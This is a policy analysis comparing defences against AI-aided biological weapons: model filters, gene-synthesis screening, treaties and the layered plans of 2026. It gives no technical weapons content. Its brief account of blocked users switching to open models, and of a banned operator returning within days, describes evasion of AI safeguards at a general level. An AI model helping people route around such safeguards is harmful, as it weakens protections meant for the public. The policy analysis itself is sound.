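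Which case is closer to the truth depends on the attacker's skill. According to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange expects AI to help people of middling ability most, because they have real skill but still have much to gain. If AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by four, someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance would rise to about 4 in 1,000, someone with a 30 per cent chance to about 63 per cent, and someone with a 95 per cent chance to about 99 per cent. The beginner gains most in proportion, but the person in the middle adds far more to the expected number of attacks. Experts at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whom Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite, also expect the largest near-term gains to go to "somewhat capable groups". The novice trials did not test such groups.

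Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the people most able to make biological weapons have mostly been the least willing to use them, which has benefited defenders. AI could weaken this protection by helping people who have the motive but lack the training. A study of how much AI helps the average biologist would not detect that change.

Counting successes also gives every attack equal weight. In January 2026 the Belfer project collected more than 40 worst-case scenarios from scientists and officials, ranging from assassinations with tens of casualties to engineered pandemics. An attack on crops, one of the three scenarios the project developed further, might kill few people directly but still disrupt food supplies across several countries.

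Very rare events can dominate the expected harm. If 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks killed ten people each and the remaining one killed 10 million, that one attack would account for 99.9 per cent of the deaths. A measure that prevented half of the small attacks would be worth having but would hardly change the expected death toll. Anyone comparing measures has to say which kind of attack they are trying to prevent, and the two camps often leave this out.

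### Do filters miss the real barrier?

Laboratory work remains an obstacle, as sceptics say, but AI may make it easier. A former official quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) thinks AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of succeeding at experiments.

In the worked example, the filter cuts the risk by a quarter when nobody switches, even though skill is harder to acquire than knowledge. The claim that filters miss the real barrier would be true if the skill were nearly impossible to acquire for everyone who needed AI's help, or if everyone with the skill already had the knowledge. The first condition seems not to hold for basic laboratory work, since some novices in the Active Site trial managed it with neither a teacher nor AI, but it might hold for the later stages of a weapons project.

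A better objection to filters is that blocked users can switch to open models. In the example, switching removed four-fifths of the filter's benefit, and the best open models are only about four months behind in general ability. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many blocked users switch, though a good one would do more to settle the value of filters than another argument about tacit knowledge. Anthropic's disclosures give mixed evidence. Its classifiers left one researcher working with weaker models, but a banned operator was back within days.

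### Can treaties stop a lone actor?

This claim is correct about inspections but less convincing about Article IV. A government can meet its duty of prevention by requiring DNA companies to screen orders or by training police to act on a warning from an AI company, and these measures do reach private people. But a government can adopt them without a treaty, so the treaty deserves credit only where it leads a government to do something it would otherwise have neglected.

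The treaty may also reduce the number of dangerous insiders. Every secret state programme trains people in weapons work and holds material that one of them could steal, so preventing a programme also prevents some of the best-equipped lone actors from emerging. This effect is plausible but hard to estimate, and the table marks it as assumed.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is meant to restrain states, while chatbot filters are meant to restrain individuals and small groups. It is therefore not much of an objection that the treaty cannot stop a lone attacker or that filters cannot stop a state. These objections become serious when a government treats one measure as a substitute for the other.

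### Cost, speed and reach

The measures also differ in who pays for them, how quickly they can take effect and whom they leave out.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How soon it can take effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filters and monitoring | Developers and innocent users | Months to build well, weeks to revise | Downloaded models |
| Withholding weights | Outside researchers and poorer countries | At once, but only before release | Developers that still publish |
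| Filtering training data | Developers, and users who need the knowledge | The next training run | Models already public |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Suppliers and their customers | October 2027 for the new US policy | Private buyers outside that policy |
| Export controls | Laboratories in importing countries | Already in force | Goods made and sold in one country |
| Laboratory norms and research review | Scientists and their institutions | Already in force, unevenly | People who hide their plans |
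| National criminal law | Police and courts | Already in force, unevenly | People who expect to die or escape |
| BWC inspections | Governments and inspected laboratories | 2032 or later, on present plans | Private people |
| Outbreak detection and response | Taxpayers | Several years | Harm done before the response |

The quickest measures tend to have the narrowest reach. A company can retrain a classifier within weeks, but only for its own users. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3 per cent of biological AI models have any safeguards. The BWC covers nearly every country, but its first inspection may be most of a decade away. Compulsory gene-synthesis screening is between the two in speed and reach, since one large country could introduce it in a year or two and influence suppliers elsewhere.

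Cost is harder to compare because the people who pay are seldom the people who benefit. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues contrast biology with cybersecurity, where companies buy protection partly because they are the victims. The public would suffer almost all the harm from a biological attack, while a company whose product contributed to it might lose little. Firms therefore have reason to spend less on safeguards than the public would want. This supports legal duties for both AI developers and DNA suppliers, regardless of how much AI has changed the risk.

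### The layered proposals of 2026

In 2026, several groups proposed combining these measures. The Belfer Center's plan, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, covers prevention, detection, attribution (finding out who was responsible), readiness, response and long-term resilience. They call the strategy "deterrence by resilience". If a country can detect an outbreak early, trace its source and recover quickly, an attacker has less to gain by causing one. They accept that checks on DNA orders may work against less sophisticated groups but not against a state. They would deter states mainly by making an attack less likely to succeed.

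Steph Guerra led a similar project at RAND, which published its report in August. The report recommends nine measures that manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse or deter attacks, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). Guerra told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". According to *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026), an October summary of the report, the RAND team sorted attackers into six types, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science is close to America's. The team found that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are hard to disrupt but easier to deter.

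This finding fits the table, but the two comparisons have different purposes. RAND considered only events about ten times as bad as the Covid-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrated on preventing a release, so its nine measures may not be the best choice against something like the anthrax letters. A government also worried about smaller attacks would need to add measures against them, such as closer supervision of laboratory staff.

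Guerra argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that gene-synthesis screening and limits on data would still miss people who can culture organisms themselves or who need no help from AI. For these people, she wants early warning of outbreaks, forensic methods that can trace an engineered virus, and a fast medical response that governments demonstrate in public by containing natural outbreaks. The public demonstration matters because attackers must know about a defence to be deterred by it. But they must also care about being identified or about failing, and an apocalyptic group or a suicidal individual may not.

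Screening in one country stops buyers who cannot order from abroad, and an early warning system can protect the places that have it. Guerra, who wants cooperation with China in particular, therefore overstates the case in writing that no set of access controls or early warning system will work if it covers only half the globe. But the worked example shows how quickly a measure loses value when people can switch, and ScholarPeer reports RAND's own, milder conclusion that several of the nine measures weaken if the United States acts alone.

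In a plan for BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle propose four layers (Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat) and two supporting ones for policy and for recruiting people to the field. Model safeguards belong mostly to Delay. The safeguards that AI companies discuss most are therefore a modest part of each of the three plans.

### Dividing money and attention

Nearly everyone who writes about layered defenses agrees that no single measure is enough, but it is harder to say which should come first. The Belfer plan lists 22 principal recommendations without prices or an order of priority, which gives a finance ministry little help in choosing among them. As a rough indication of the plan's emphasis, six concern prevention and 16 concern detecting, tracing, surviving or recovering from an outbreak. Prevention's share of the costs would probably be even smaller, since those 16 include a nationwide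 monitoring system, a reserve of manufacturing capacity and industrial policy modeled on the CHIPS and Science Act.

Smaller studies have been more willing to choose among measures. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) selects seven for their feasibility and likely effect. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* looks for high returns at low cost, and its first recommendation is to fund NIST, which will write the American screening standards. A second paper from the Belfer Center puts model safeguards, enforced by licensed private auditors, before treaties.

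Spending on outbreak detection and response has an advantage in any such ranking because it also helps against natural outbreaks, while filters have no comparable second use. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that Covid-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by the International Monetary Fund's estimate, about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. A monitoring system that shortened the next natural pandemic would justify much of its cost, so even sceptics about AI have no reason to oppose it.

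Each measure also prevents fewer successful attempts when the others work well. In the worked example, the filter prevents 0.5 successes per 1,000 attempts when nobody switches, but only 0.25 once controls have halved access to materials. This is a reason to strengthen a layer that barely exists before perfecting another. A law that extends gene-synthesis screening to private buyers therefore probably deserves attention before a further small improvement in classifiers.

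The measures draw on different budgets, so money is less of a constraint than the dispute between the two camps suggests. If Anthropic cut its spending on classifiers, none of the savings would go to inspectors in Geneva. The measures do compete for legislators' time and a small number of experts. Scharfman and Strahle write that the interventions exist but lack teams to deploy them. A workshop of the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that most of the technology for deterrence and defence is available but nobody has yet joined it into a working system.

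Joining the layers could be relatively inexpensive. RAND's report recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since signs that each would dismiss alone may form a pattern when combined. A flagged conversation and a doubtful DNA order are each weak evidence, but they mean more if they come from the same person in the same month. Companies would, however, be sharing records about customers who are nearly all innocent, so a pooled system needs strict rules on who can search it and how long it keeps the data.

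The BWC gets little attention in these plans. None of the Belfer plan's 22 principal recommendations mentions it, and the closest are proposals for a network of senior leaders and a dialogue with China. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes the Convention as older than current AI and poorly suited to the challenges AI creates. This is fair criticism of its procedures, though the general purpose criterion already covers any weapon made with AI. Plans that leave out the treaty also neglect one of the few measures that aim to stop a state from starting a programme. Supporting it would take few resources from the other layers. The Working Group's draft would add three staff in Geneva, a trivial expense compared with a national monitoring system, and the talks mainly need governments to be willing to compromise.
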